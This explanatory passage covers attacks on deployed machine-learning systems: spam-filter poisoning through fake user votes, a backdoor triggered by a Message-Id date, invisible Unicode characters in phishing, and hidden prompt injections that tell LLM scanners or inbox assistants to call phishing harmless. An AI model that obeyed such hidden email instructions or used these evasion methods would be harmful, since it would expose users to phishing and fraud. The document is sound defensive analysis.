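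Much of the argument was about evasion, though it was called poisoning. But Postini also described actual poisoning, in which users report missed spam containing innocent words and the filter starts to count those words against legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming cites a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd that supports this. When they added common English words to the spam used for training and testing, the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They proposed ignoring common words or treating them as neutral.

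Graham-Cumming also tried to poison a filter in the spammer's favour. In many Bayesian filters, a word's spam probability is the number of spam messages containing it divided by the total number of spam messages. Flooding the filter with spam messages that each contain only a random eight-letter word increases the divisor and so lowers the probability of every genuine spam word. This was possible because the filter in the test learned automatically from every message it classified. After 341,700 one-word messages, the filter's detection rate fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. The attacker got 101 real spam messages delivered, each of which required more than 3,000 extra messages, and the filter became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail.

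Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". The 2008 results suggest that "impractical" is too strong for attacks that block legitimate mail, but Mason wrote after reading them that no spammers seemed to have used the similar 2004 attack in the intervening four years. Spammers probably had little financial reason to use it, since each wants their own campaign delivered and damaging a filter helps every other spammer just as much.

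### Fake votes at Hotmail

Web mail gave spammers a more direct method. Many filters learn from users who move messages out of the junk folder, and a spammer with enough accounts can supply that feedback. Microsoft's SmartScreen filter, for example, learns from user feedback and from volunteers who classify mail, according to the company's *Fighting Junk Email*.

In June 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen, whom it had already sued for spamming in 2003, along with several associates and companies. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) describes the complaint, which alleged that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* adds that the accounts were used to move up to 200,000 messages a day out of their junk folders. An associate of Mizhen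 then allegedly contacted Microsoft, cited the statistics as proof that people wanted the mail, and persuaded the company to unblock it.

These are Microsoft's allegations, and Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment. Still, Microsoft had little reason to invent the embarrassing claim that its own staff believed the false statistics. If the account is right, this real-world attack succeeded, partly by misleading a person. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) concluded that developers of any filter that learns from users should expect the same kind of attack.

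New accounts look suspicious, so other spammers used stolen ones. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of user votes at a large web mail provider and found that programs were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Because of these votes, the provider took longer to block the computers sending the spam. By grouping accounts that voted alike, the researchers identified 1.1 million accounts that had probably been hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. This is better evidence of how common the attack was than a lawsuit against one group, because it comes from the provider's own voting records.

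Legitimate marketers had the same idea. A client of Word to the Wise, an email delivery consultancy, proposed signing up for hundreds or thousands of accounts and clicking "not spam" on its own mail. The consultancy strongly advised against it because Yahoo, Hotmail and AOL watched for this tactic.

### Four attempts on Gmail

In the best-known case, described in *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to throw off Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

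Bursztein worked on Google's defences against abuse, so there is little reason to doubt that the attempts took place. He does not disclose how many reports or accounts were involved, who was behind them, how Google recognised them, or whether any of them changed what the filter let through. Some may have succeeded despite the word "attempts", since a company would have good reason to keep quiet about a success and could not count an attack it never noticed. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so a spammer who shifted one model might still have had to get past the others.

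Bursztein also describes the reverse attack, in which people report legitimate content as abusive to hurt a competitor or take revenge, as with the one-star campaign against CNN's app. The recommended defence is to check whether the reports are genuine and combine them with other evidence before penalising anyone. It is also risky to assume that whoever benefits from false reports made them, since attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to hide their own involvement.

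Bursztein's post still seems to be the most recent public account of attackers poisoning a named provider's filter through user reports. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reports that attackers tamper with companies' AI security features, but a security vendor's general warning is much weaker evidence. Newer academic attacks are mostly tested offline. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025), an attacker made a text-message filter treat chosen words, such as "your", as signs of legitimate messages, mainly by deleting spam that contained them and copying legitimate texts that did. An outsider cannot delete a provider's records, but a false "not spam" report has a similar effect because it removes an example from the filter's spam data.

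### Limits, comparisons and a fixed test

Bursztein recommends three defences for a filter that learns from its users. The first is to limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, either by capping the number of reports counted per user or by giving each further report from the same user less weight. If 1,000 accounts each reported 500 spam messages as legitimate, a cap of five per account would reduce 500,000 false reports to 5,000.

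A limit like this forces an attacker to use more accounts, so it helps less against someone who already has many. Mizhen allegedly used millions of accounts to move up to 200,000 messages a day. If those messages were spread evenly over two million accounts, each account would move one every ten days, well below any limit a provider could impose on honest users.

The provider can also compare each newly trained model with the old one before relying on it. In a dark launch, for example, the new model classifies real mail alongside the old one, and engineers examine where the two models disagree. If the new model suddenly accepts thousands of messages from one sender that the old model blocked, the engineers should find out why. Finally, the provider can keep a "golden" set of known attacks and normal mail, and refuse to release any model that misclassifies it. Unlike the training data, this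 set does not take in new user reports, so false reports cannot change its labels.

### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the security company Kaspersky tested the limits of such checks by attacking its own product. DeepQuarantine is a neural network that holds back suspicious emails until the company can write new spam rules. It looks only at technical headers, including the sender's mail program and the Message-Id, a code that identifies each email. Its training labels come automatically from the verdicts of Kaspersky's main spam engine.

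The imagined attack applies the focused attack of 2008 to headers instead of words. The attacker wants a rival company's mail quarantined, so they copy the style of the rival's headers, add obvious advertising or known phishing links to the body, and send the messages to Kaspersky's customers. The main engine correctly labels these messages as spam, and DeepQuarantine, which doesn't use the body, learns to associate the rival's headers with spam.

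In the offline test, the attack worked once the false messages exceeded about 5% of the training data. That would be more than 5 million emails in a training set of 100 million, and Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect them. The researchers then built a backdoor, which makes the model give the wrong answer only when a marker is present. Some mail programs write the date and time into the Message-Id, so the researchers used the date on which the new model would go into use as the marker in the false messages. With this backdoor, 0.1% of the training data was enough, or 100,000 emails.

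Neither attack noticeably changed the model's precision (the share of its alarms that are right) or recall (the share of spam it finds). The researchers had put the same proportion of false messages into the test data, so a model that had learned the false lesson was scored as correct on those messages. A provider that draws its training and test data from the same incoming mail would miss the attack for the same reason. A fixed test set avoids this, but Securelist points out that mail changes, so the set gradually goes out of date.

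Comparing old and new models worked better once the researchers changed how they measured the difference. Standard statistical tests found significant differences even between two models trained on clean data, because the large number of emails made trivial changes significant. With smaller samples, the tests often missed the attack. The researchers switched to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. If 1% of legitimate emails went from a suspicion score of 0.1 to 0.9 and the rest didn't change, the distance would be 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. They compared the distance between the old and new models with the normal variation between clean models from different periods, and this method detected both attacks.

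Comparing models, even in a dark launch, could not detect a delayed version of the attack, in which the false messages carried a date one year ahead. No real email has that marker until the date arrives, so the new model behaves just like a clean one until then. Finding the attack would require searching the training data for suspicious patterns, such as a group of emails dated next year.

The attacker would need to know which headers the model uses and how Kaspersky collects its training data. The company had published some of these details. The article's warning that the rival could lose contact with Kaspersky's customers also overstates the damage. DeepQuarantine only delays messages, and delivers them after a second scan unless a new rule blocks them.

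## Invisible characters and hidden instructions in phishing email

Poisoning Kaspersky's filter took at least 100,000 false emails, but a single character may be enough to mislead a filter about one message, because the filter and the recipient do not read the same thing. Most emails are written in web code, which a mail program turns into the text on screen. The sender can include invisible characters or shrink a passage until nobody can see it. In 2025 and 2026, phishers used these methods for evasion, both to hide suspicious words from filters and to show filters text that the recipient would never see.

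### An invisible character inside "funding"

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block of 128 "tag" characters that contains an invisible copy of the English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Its designers meant the block for labelling the language of a text, but hardly anyone uses it for that now. It became well known in 2025 through research on prompt injection, because most people cannot see a sentence written in tag characters but a language model can read it. Researchers call hiding text this way ASCII smuggling, after the older character set that the block copies.

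*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how Microsoft searched customers' email for such hidden sentences. The first search flagged any message with a tag character, including messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters. After the researchers excluded these emojis, most of the remaining matches came from security software and people testing the technique, so a sudden rise in matches would be easy to see.

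On 8 February 2026 the search matched about 21,000 messages, and the next day more than 1.3 million. The 8th was a Sunday, but the count had also been low on the working days before it. The daily total peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. The sender sent huge volumes on weekdays and almost nothing at weekends. Weekday volume had fallen by about 80% by late March, and heavy use of the characters ended after 15 May.

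About 96% of the matches came from senders with finance-themed names, which combined a few words such as "rocket", "boost" and "capital". Their emails offered business loans and credit lines. In the emails the researchers sampled, the sender had put one invisible tag character, a copy of the ordinary space, inside words such as "funding". People still read "funding", but the code contained "fun", the invisible character and "ding". The sampled emails contained no hidden sentences, which surprised the researchers.

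### Normalising before or after splitting the text

Before a model can classify a message, other software has to tokenise the text, which means turning it into units the model knows. These tokens may be whole words, as in older spam filters, or pieces of words, as in language models. Normalisation converts different ways of writing the same thing into one standard form, for example by making all letters lower case or deleting invisible characters.

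Splitting words with invisible characters works only if the filter scores the words before removing those characters. Suppose a filter adds up word scores and blocks any message that totals 0 or more. "Funding" adds 3, "loan" adds 2, and the rest of the message subtracts 1, so the total is 4 and the filter blocks the message. If the sender splits both words, the fragment "fun" subtracts 0.5 and the other fragments add nothing. The total falls to -1.5, and the message gets through.

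| Order of the steps | Tokens the model receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise, then tokenise | funding, loan | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 |
| Tokenise, then normalise | fun, ding, lo, an | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 |

If the software deletes the invisible characters before tokenising the text, the words close up again. If the tokeniser runs first, it cuts the words in two, and deleting the characters afterwards leaves the fragments separate, so the message passes. A simple search for the word "funding" also finds nothing if it runs before the characters are deleted.

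These scores are invented, and a language model might recognise the word from its pieces. Microsoft therefore describes a possible weakness that each operator should test for, and recommends stripping invisible characters before any matching. Its own filter can also extract the text from a picture of the message. This gives the filter the words the recipient sees, whatever characters the sender used, though it presumably takes more computing than deleting the invisible characters.

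### Whether the characters helped the sender

The trick seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's filters. Microsoft said it caught over 99% of the messages with checks that did not depend on detecting the tag characters, such as those on the sender's reputation, the links and the sending computer. It did not say what happened to the rest, and 1% of the peak day's messages would be nearly 24,000 emails.

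The 99% figure also doesn't show whether the characters fooled the models that read text, because the filter would flag a message from a sender already known to be bad either way. Measuring the effect would require comparing these emails with similar ones that lacked the characters, and Microsoft published no such comparison. Other companies' filters may have done worse.

The sender also benefited from sending most of the emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, because they then came from computers that also send ordinary newsletters. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its content checks reach the same verdict with or without invisible characters. That is reassuring only if the checks judge the plain version correctly, and the service still relayed these emails.

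The loan campaign began before the sender started using invisible characters. The security company Fortra had described the campaign about a year before Microsoft did, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns*, and it continued after the sender stopped using the characters. The sender may have dropped them because they had stopped helping or had never helped.

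### How a rare character gives the sender away

A filter can easily recognise a disguise that almost no legitimate sender uses. Suppose tag characters, apart from those in the three flags, appear in 1 of every 100 spam messages and 1 of every 100,000 legitimate ones. A filter that adds up logarithms would then add the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, to the score of any message containing them. The disguised message that scored −1.5 would now score 5.4, more than the 4 it would have scored without the disguise.

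Random dictionary words similarly made a message look more like spam in Lowd and Meek's experiments, because so many spammers had used them. Tag characters are a much stronger sign because honest senders have little reason to use them. To use this sign, the filter has to detect the characters before normalisation deletes them. It also has to allow for flag emoji that contain them, such as the Welsh flag, or it will penalise legitimate messages.

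Other kinds of hidden text are much weaker evidence of phishing. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* points out that legitimate emails often contain hidden text, for example in footers and in markup for screen readers. If hidden text appeared in 60% of phishing emails and 30% of legitimate ones, finding it would only double the odds that an email is phishing. Mimecast, which sells email security, therefore recommends combining it with other evidence, such as the sender's past behaviour.

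### Emails that address the scanner

Some security products now use a language model to check whether an email is phishing. A phisher can try to influence the result by hiding an instruction in the email. This is prompt injection, like the links that planted preferences in assistants' memory, but the hidden instruction only has to work once.

In August 2025, a researcher named Anurag described a fake warning about an expiring Gmail password. Its code contained prompt-style text that seemed designed to send an AI model into long, irrelevant reasoning. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* presents this as an attempt to distract security tools, but its effect on any tool is conjecture. Apostol's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (2025) is more careful and refers only to "possible" hidden prompts.

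An email sent on 6 September 2025 posed as an invoice from Booking.com, and its attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, a hidden section contained irrelevant remarks in several languages, an instruction to language models to classify the email as harmless, and a ready-made assessment that described it as a routine, low-risk business notice. A model that copied this assessment would have given the phisher's preferred answer in the right format. The security company StrongestLayer, which reported the email, found similar text in a file that the attachment downloaded.

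A third type of text imitates the material an AI assistant receives from its own software. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, found it in a campaign that used fake document-sharing notices to steal passwords. Below the notice and a long blank space, small grey text imitated data about the user's open browser tabs. The text then switched to the first person, as if the assistant were explaining its own policy, which included ignoring any embedded instructions.

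Scholten and Filar, of the email-security company Sublime Security, think this was meant to make a scanner overlook the phishing link. That is plausible but not certain, because the text contains no instruction to classify the email as harmless. They acknowledge that part of the text could have been a tracking marker. The phisher might also have written the email with a browser assistant and pasted in some of the assistant's instructions by mistake.

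Attackers can also target the recipient's AI assistant, since a person who distrusts strangers' emails may still trust their own software's summary of them. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an email, analysed by the security company Barracuda, that visibly offered a password-protected attachment. If the victim ignored the attachment, a hidden instruction could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent when it summarised the inbox. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained an instruction for the assistant to add a false task to its summary, which was to change a supplier's payment details.

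### Burying the lure in innocent text

Many phishers hide harmless text in their emails instead of instructions to the scanner. Bertiger and Wescott, also of Sublime Security, describe two examples from 2026. A false warning about cloud storage contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in font size zero. A fake health-insurance announcement contained a scene from an online romance novel in almost the same colour as the background.

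Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but it contains no instruction for a model to follow. It is closer to a good-word attack with the good words hidden from the recipient. The newsletter was a sensible choice because its text had presumably already reached many inboxes.

Innocent text works best against a scanner that averages over the whole message. If a 60-word lure has an average suspicion of 0.9 and the phisher adds 540 words with an average of 0.1, the message as a whole comes to:

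(60 × 0.9 + 540 × 0.1) / 600 = 0.18

A scanner that judged each passage separately and acted on the worst one would still find the lure.

The position of added text also matters. *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks* (2026), a university poster, reports that harmless words at the start of a phishing email changed 3.8% of a detector's verdicts, while the same kind of words at the end changed 0.7%. Having a language model rewrite the email changed 11.7%. Phishers usually put filler at the end, where the recipient is less likely to notice it, but they could put invisible text at the start.

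Such padding is not new, although some reports suggest it is. In March 2026, according to SC Media's *Phishing emails target AI defenses with unique obfuscation*, the security company KnowBe4 described 40 emails that had an average of 157 line breaks between the lure and the harmless text. But CyberScoop had already covered a study of 40 such emails by Egress, a company that KnowBe4 owned, and Egress (2024) describes the method in nearly the same words. The 2026 figures therefore appear to be at least a year and a half old, so they don't show whether the method has recently become more common.

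The most extreme padding was in a fake SharePoint page examined in *"Comment stuffing" in an HTML phishing attachment* (Kopriva, 2026). The page's working part took up about 11 kilobytes and was followed by more than 430,000 copies of the letter X, which made up roughly 97% of the file. Kopriva thinks the padding was most likely meant to exhaust a scanner's limit on time or text, so that the scanner would cut its analysis short or skip it, but he calls this "informed speculation". He also notes that a capable model would easily recognise the padding. The client's email filter had caught the message.

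### How common the hidden text is

Bertiger and Wescott say the best-known kind of injection, which orders a model to ignore its instructions, makes up less than 1%, apparently of the prompt injections they find. They say nearly all the rest is innocent filler. Wescott told IT Brew in May 2026 that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of the filler in one week. Neither figure comes with the number of emails Sublime examined. Barracuda also did not indicate the scale of the campaign it reported.

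The most quoted statistic is about websites, and the researchers behind it did not examine any email. Mimecast writes that indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction sits in an email, web page or other outside content, is "growing fast", and cites a 32% rise that Google recorded between November 2025 and February 2026. The figure comes from a Google post about a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had the language model Gemini judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand.

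The 32% is the relative increase in pages that Google's researchers classed as malicious. Google published no totals, so the number could have gone from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive's size also varies from month to month, and Google does not say whether it corrected for that. Most of what the researchers found was unsophisticated, and much of it looked like pranks or experiments by individual website owners. Mimecast adds that the rise included hidden payment instructions, but the malicious examples in Google's post involve stealing data and deleting files.

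### How well it works

"We did not see it work," Wescott told IT Brew about the innocent filler, though he could imagine it working in some circumstances. Sublime's product flagged both examples the company published and the emails with the false browser data. None of the other reports shows that hidden text changed a scanner's verdict either.

Most of these reports come from companies that sell email security. These companies have a reason to publicise new threats, especially ones their products stop, and they cannot describe an email that their products missed and nobody reported. The reports are therefore good evidence that phishers are trying to influence AI scanners, but weak evidence of how often they succeed. Kopriva's account is more independent, but it covers only one email.

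In an offline experiment reported in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to treat all mail as safe to 1,000 phishing emails. Grok-3 let through 12.3% of them, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 1.3%. These figures probably exaggerate the instruction's effect, because the models also made mistakes without it. Grok-3 had been only 88% accurate on the collection that the emails came from.

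In a second test, the instructions seem to have backfired against Claude and GPT-4o. Hasan and colleagues first had phishing emails rewritten in polished business language, after which Claude missed 12.7% of them and GPT-4o 4.2%. When they added various instructions to the rewritten emails, Claude missed only 2.9% and GPT-4o 1.1%, although Grok-3's miss rate rose from zero to 1.6%. Honest emails seldom contain instructions to a classifier, so adding them may have made the phishing easier to detect, as the tag characters did.

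Phishing websites offer more room for hidden text, and attacks on their detectors have worked better. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built fake login pages for ten well-known brands and inserted each of 25 messages in each of eight places, making 2,000 pages. Without the messages, every model recognised every page as phishing. The table shows how often the messages stopped a model from recognising a phishing page, under three sets of instructions to the model, and how many legitimate sites the strongest defence wrongly flagged.

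| Model | Simple question | Detailed instructions | Full defence | Legitimate sites flagged under full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 25.2% |

The full defence marks the page's content as untrusted, gives the model a list of the brand's real web addresses, and rejects answers in the wrong format. It was less effective when Koide and colleagues inserted messages into copies of 25 real phishing sites, where GPT-5 still failed 8.9% of the time. All four models are well behind current ones.

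The most successful messages were false explanations, such as a claim that the page belonged to a university's security training. These worked on GPT-5 58.3% of the time when it was given the simple question. Plausible false information worked better than commands, as it did with the trading agents, which ignored injected orders but were misled by false news.

Koide and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model called the page safe, refused to answer, or gave an unreadable answer. A failed scan helps a phisher as much as a safe verdict if the mail provider delivers messages it couldn't scan. If the provider holds them for review, the failure only causes a delay. Kopriva cites KnowBe4's statement that some products release a message when the AI scan takes too long.

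## How the cases differ from the image-classifier attack

Like someone attacking an image classifier, a phisher who hides text in an email tries to change the model's input without changing what a person sees. Most other attacks on deployed systems have less in common with the image attack.

| Attack | Goal | What the attacker can change | What limits the change | Access and feedback | Does the model change meanwhile? | Cost of failure | Evidence |
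|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Wrong label | Any pixel | A size limit | Weights, or many queries | No | None | Mostly offline; live tests on cars and AI assistants |
| Fake ratings | Move an item on other people's lists | Ratings and reviews from the attacker's accounts | Number of accounts; plausible profiles | Recommendations shown to those accounts | Yes | Lost accounts | Offline for recommendations; in the wild for displayed ratings |
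| Fake visits and plays | A place on a list, or royalties | Visits, clicks, plays | Bot and fraud checks | Public lists and counts; removals | Yes | Lost accounts, prosecution | Live test on five sites; in the wild |
| Planted AI recommendations | Get a product named | Links, web pages, comments | What the assistant saves or finds | Answers to the attacker's own questions | Stored notes and search results do | Removal, lower search rank | Attempts in the wild; live tests |
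| Timber Hill trades | Sell back at a higher price | The traders' own orders | Money; other traders | Order book, trade confirmations | Not for months | Trading loss, prosecution | In the wild, with court findings |
| Spoofing | A better price | The spoofer's own orders | Money; the risk of a fill | Order book | Varies by victim | Unwanted trade, prosecution | In the wild; gradient version offline |
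| False or altered news | Move a price or mislead a program | Posts, headlines | Access to a trusted source; denials | Market prices | Rarely within minutes | Exposure, prosecution | False news in the wild; altered text offline |
| Disguised spam | Deliver an advertisement | The whole message | It must still persuade | Test accounts, returned mail | Yes | One lost message | In the wild; live test; offline |
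| Poisoned spam filter | Deliver spam or block other mail | Mail and "not spam" votes | Number of accounts; caps on votes | Whether mail arrives | Yes, which is the aim | Lost accounts, lawsuits | In the wild; offline |
| Hidden text in phishing | Pass a scanner | The message's code | It must look normal on screen | Usually very little | Sometimes | Easier detection | Attempts in the wild; effect unproven |

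Only the image attacker has to limit the size of the change. A spammer can rewrite a whole message, and a phisher can hide 500 words as easily as five. Money, accounts and other people's reactions limit the other attackers instead.

### Gain minus cost

The image attacker maximises the loss *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*) while keeping every entry of *d* between −*e* and *e*. The attacker of a deployed system chooses from a set *S* of possible actions, such as rewording an email, opening fifty accounts or doing nothing. For each action *a*, let *q* be the chance that it works, *G* the gain if it does, *F* the penalty if it fails, and *C* the cost of trying. The attacker's problem is:

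choose *a* from *S* to maximise *q*(*a*)*G*(*a*) − (1 − *q*(*a*))*F*(*a*) − *C*(*a*)

The image attack is a special case in which *S* contains only changes within the size limit, no change is penalized, and the attacker's gain is measured by the model's loss function.

Under this formula, a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what a failure costs. The spoofer in the earlier example made $2 on each successful round trip and lost $18 each time somebody accepted the false order, and so had to succeed more than 90% of the time to make money. A spammer who pays almost nothing per message can profit even if only 0.1% of messages succeed.

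The formula also explains why an attacker might choose the less effective of two methods. Suppose a phisher can blur the logo on a fake login page for $20, which gets the page past a detector 30% of the time. A gradient attack would work 90% of the time but take $500 of programming. If a page that gets through earns $500 and a failure carries no penalty, the expected profits are:

blurred logo: 0.3 × 500 − 20 = $130

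gradient attack: 0.9 × 500 − 500 = −$50

The gradient attack is the better choice only if a successful page earns more than $800 or the phisher can reuse the program. If the phisher uses it for ten pages, the programming costs $50 a page and the expected profit rises to $400.

*S* also includes actions that bypass the model. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) examines a published attack on a healthcare model. The attack would need help from the organisation's technical staff, who could bypass the model. The paper argues that researchers judge attacks less strictly than defences, and so accept attackers with implausible access.

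The gain need not be money, as with the hacked Associated Press account and the sex manual on Pat Robertson's page. Attackers also don't always find the best action. The formula is only a rough guide to which attacks are worthwhile, because outsiders can seldom estimate *q* or *G* well.

### From features to real emails, orders and accounts

A spam filter's model receives features of an email rather than the email itself. Features are numbers that other code calculates from the email, such as how often each word occurs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this "feature space" from the "problem space" of real objects such as emails.

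Let φ be the code that turns a real object *z* into features *x* = φ(*z*). An attacker can use a gradient to find a change δ to the features that would fool the model, but still needs a real object with the features *x* + δ. Usually nobody can run φ backwards to find such an object, and it may not exist. For example, δ might require a customer to give a film 3.7 stars on a site that accepts only whole numbers.

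Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on the real object:

- The attacker must be able to make the change. A trader can add orders but not remove a competitor's.
- The object must still do its job. A reworded advertisement has to sell something.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it, such as an analyst who reviews suspicious accounts.
- It must survive preprocessing. Invisible characters inside "funding" achieve nothing if the filter deletes them before it splits the text into words.

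Meeting these constraints often changes other features too. If *T* is the attacker's sequence of changes to the object, the result is:

φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. Suppose a shop blocks accounts with a suspicion score of 0 or more, and a fake account scores 3. The attacker finds a mix of ratings that would lower the score by 4. But the shop accepts ratings only from buyers, so the attacker has fifty accounts order goods to one address, which adds 2 to each score. The account ends up at 1, and the shop blocks it. Side effects can also help the attacker by chance, because they do not follow the gradient in either direction.

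Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real object can fool a model only if some allowed change to the features would fool it. The reverse holds if the attacker can turn every allowed change to the features into a real object. Images nearly meet this condition, since someone who uploads a picture can set each pixel separately. The theorem covers only attacks that make the model give a wrong answer, so it does not apply to a spammer who gets through by using a trusted sender's account.

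These constraints make an attack harder but not impossible. In an offline experiment with about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The altered apps, which took a few minutes each to make on average, evaded a leading malware classifier and a hardened version of it. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews attacks on models that use data in rows and columns, such as bank records. It finds that the gradient methods are mostly image attacks with feasibility constraints added. In the review, 44 studies considered whether their changes were feasible, but only 15 tested whether an attack on one model also worked on another, which attackers depend on when they cannot see the target model.

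### Blurred logos and a phishing contest

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for gradient attacks in the records of a commercial detector of phishing websites. The detector was a natural target for such attacks because it used several image classifiers, for example to recognise company logos. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 of them to human analysts because its classifications were uncertain.

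Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages before they had found 100 that might be deliberate attacks on the classifiers. On these, the phishers changed the style of the company's name 25 times, blurred the logo 23 times and cropped it 20 times. On 16 pages they left the name out. Some pages combined several tricks. None of these tricks requires a gradient, though Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove nobody used one. They published screenshots of all 100 pages so that other researchers can check their judgement.

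The second source was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. After each attempt, the detectors returned a probability that the page was phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Final rank | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people; finished on day 42 |
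| 2 | 343 | – |
| 3 | 608 | One person; finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The contest ranked equally successful teams by how few queries they used, and research papers often measure an attack's effort the same way. The winners used the fewest queries but were the last of the four to finish. They had planned to copy the detectors' models, which takes many queries, but switched to using their knowledge of web code when they saw how few queries the leader had used. They didn't work for the full 42 days, since they deliberately waited to see how others did. Still, a criminal who could query freely would probably prefer the fourth team's method.

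The third case study by Apruzzese and colleagues is Facebook's spam defence, where each of the four layers adds to a spammer's costs. Research papers rarely consider such costs, and 27% of the 88 papers they reviewed did not mention economics. Of the same 88, 63% ran experiments on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion.

### What outsiders can reach

An attacker's options also depend on what a company exposes. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about what outsiders could do with their systems.

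About 33% said outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs but could not reach the training data or the model. Another 25% said outsiders had no access. Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion. The classic image attack therefore assumes access that few of these companies gave.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries companies allowed with the number that published attacks needed. Of 11 black-box attacks, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. Most of the others allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

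This mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works where the limit is higher. About 24% of participants allowed more than 1,000 queries. Lowd and Meek's search for the smallest change that would disguise a spam email typically took 261,000 queries against one of their filters, so few systems would allow it other than the roughly 16% with no limit.

The survey probably understates how much access outsiders have to training data. About 72% of participants said outsiders could not access their training data, but more than half of that group used some data from public sources, and 10% got more than three-quarters of their data that way. A mail provider might truthfully say that nobody outside can open its training files, even though spammers write many of the messages in them.

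The answers are also self-reported, and 70 of the 271 participants did not finish the questionnaire. The sample covers many industries, with large groups in healthcare and cybersecurity, so its percentages do not apply directly to recommenders, trading programs or email filters.

### Inside a product with millions of users

Evtimov and colleagues had complete knowledge of a system's code and models, which most outsiders lack, yet their attacks seldom worked on the first attempt. They therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs, so that the attacker can't get the feedback needed to improve.

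Evtimov and colleagues also found that companies can be slow to repair a model. Other programs may depend on the pattern of its outputs, and stored data may depend on the old version, so engineers have to run both versions side by side for a while. The weakness stays open in the meantime. The researchers had more success leaving the model unchanged and putting separate checks in front of it, which engineers could update quickly.

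They conclude that the small changes most researchers study are not a significant concern for deployed systems. Most of the relevant attackers cannot make such precise changes, and nothing restricts them to small ones. Simpler attacks are more likely and just as hard to stop. Their account is valuable because they had full access, but it includes no success rates or description of the product, so outsiders cannot check it.

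### Do companies need robust models?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not pay for a robust model, meaning one trained to resist adversarial changes. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, a robust one is less accurate by *z*, and a share *p* of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when:

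*z* = *A* × *p*

If a company's model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worth having only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%. This threshold doesn't account for training the robust model, which can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as standard training.

Real robust models lose more than that. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison lost about 6 points of accuracy on clean pictures and was only about 75% accurate under attack. With those figures, attacks would have to make up more than 7% of inputs to justify the robust model.

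The result depends heavily on assuming that all errors are equally harmful. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the 7% falls to about 0.08%, or one input in 1,300. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. They say that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others should take robustness seriously. They also make an exception for products that attackers can take apart at home, such as antivirus software.

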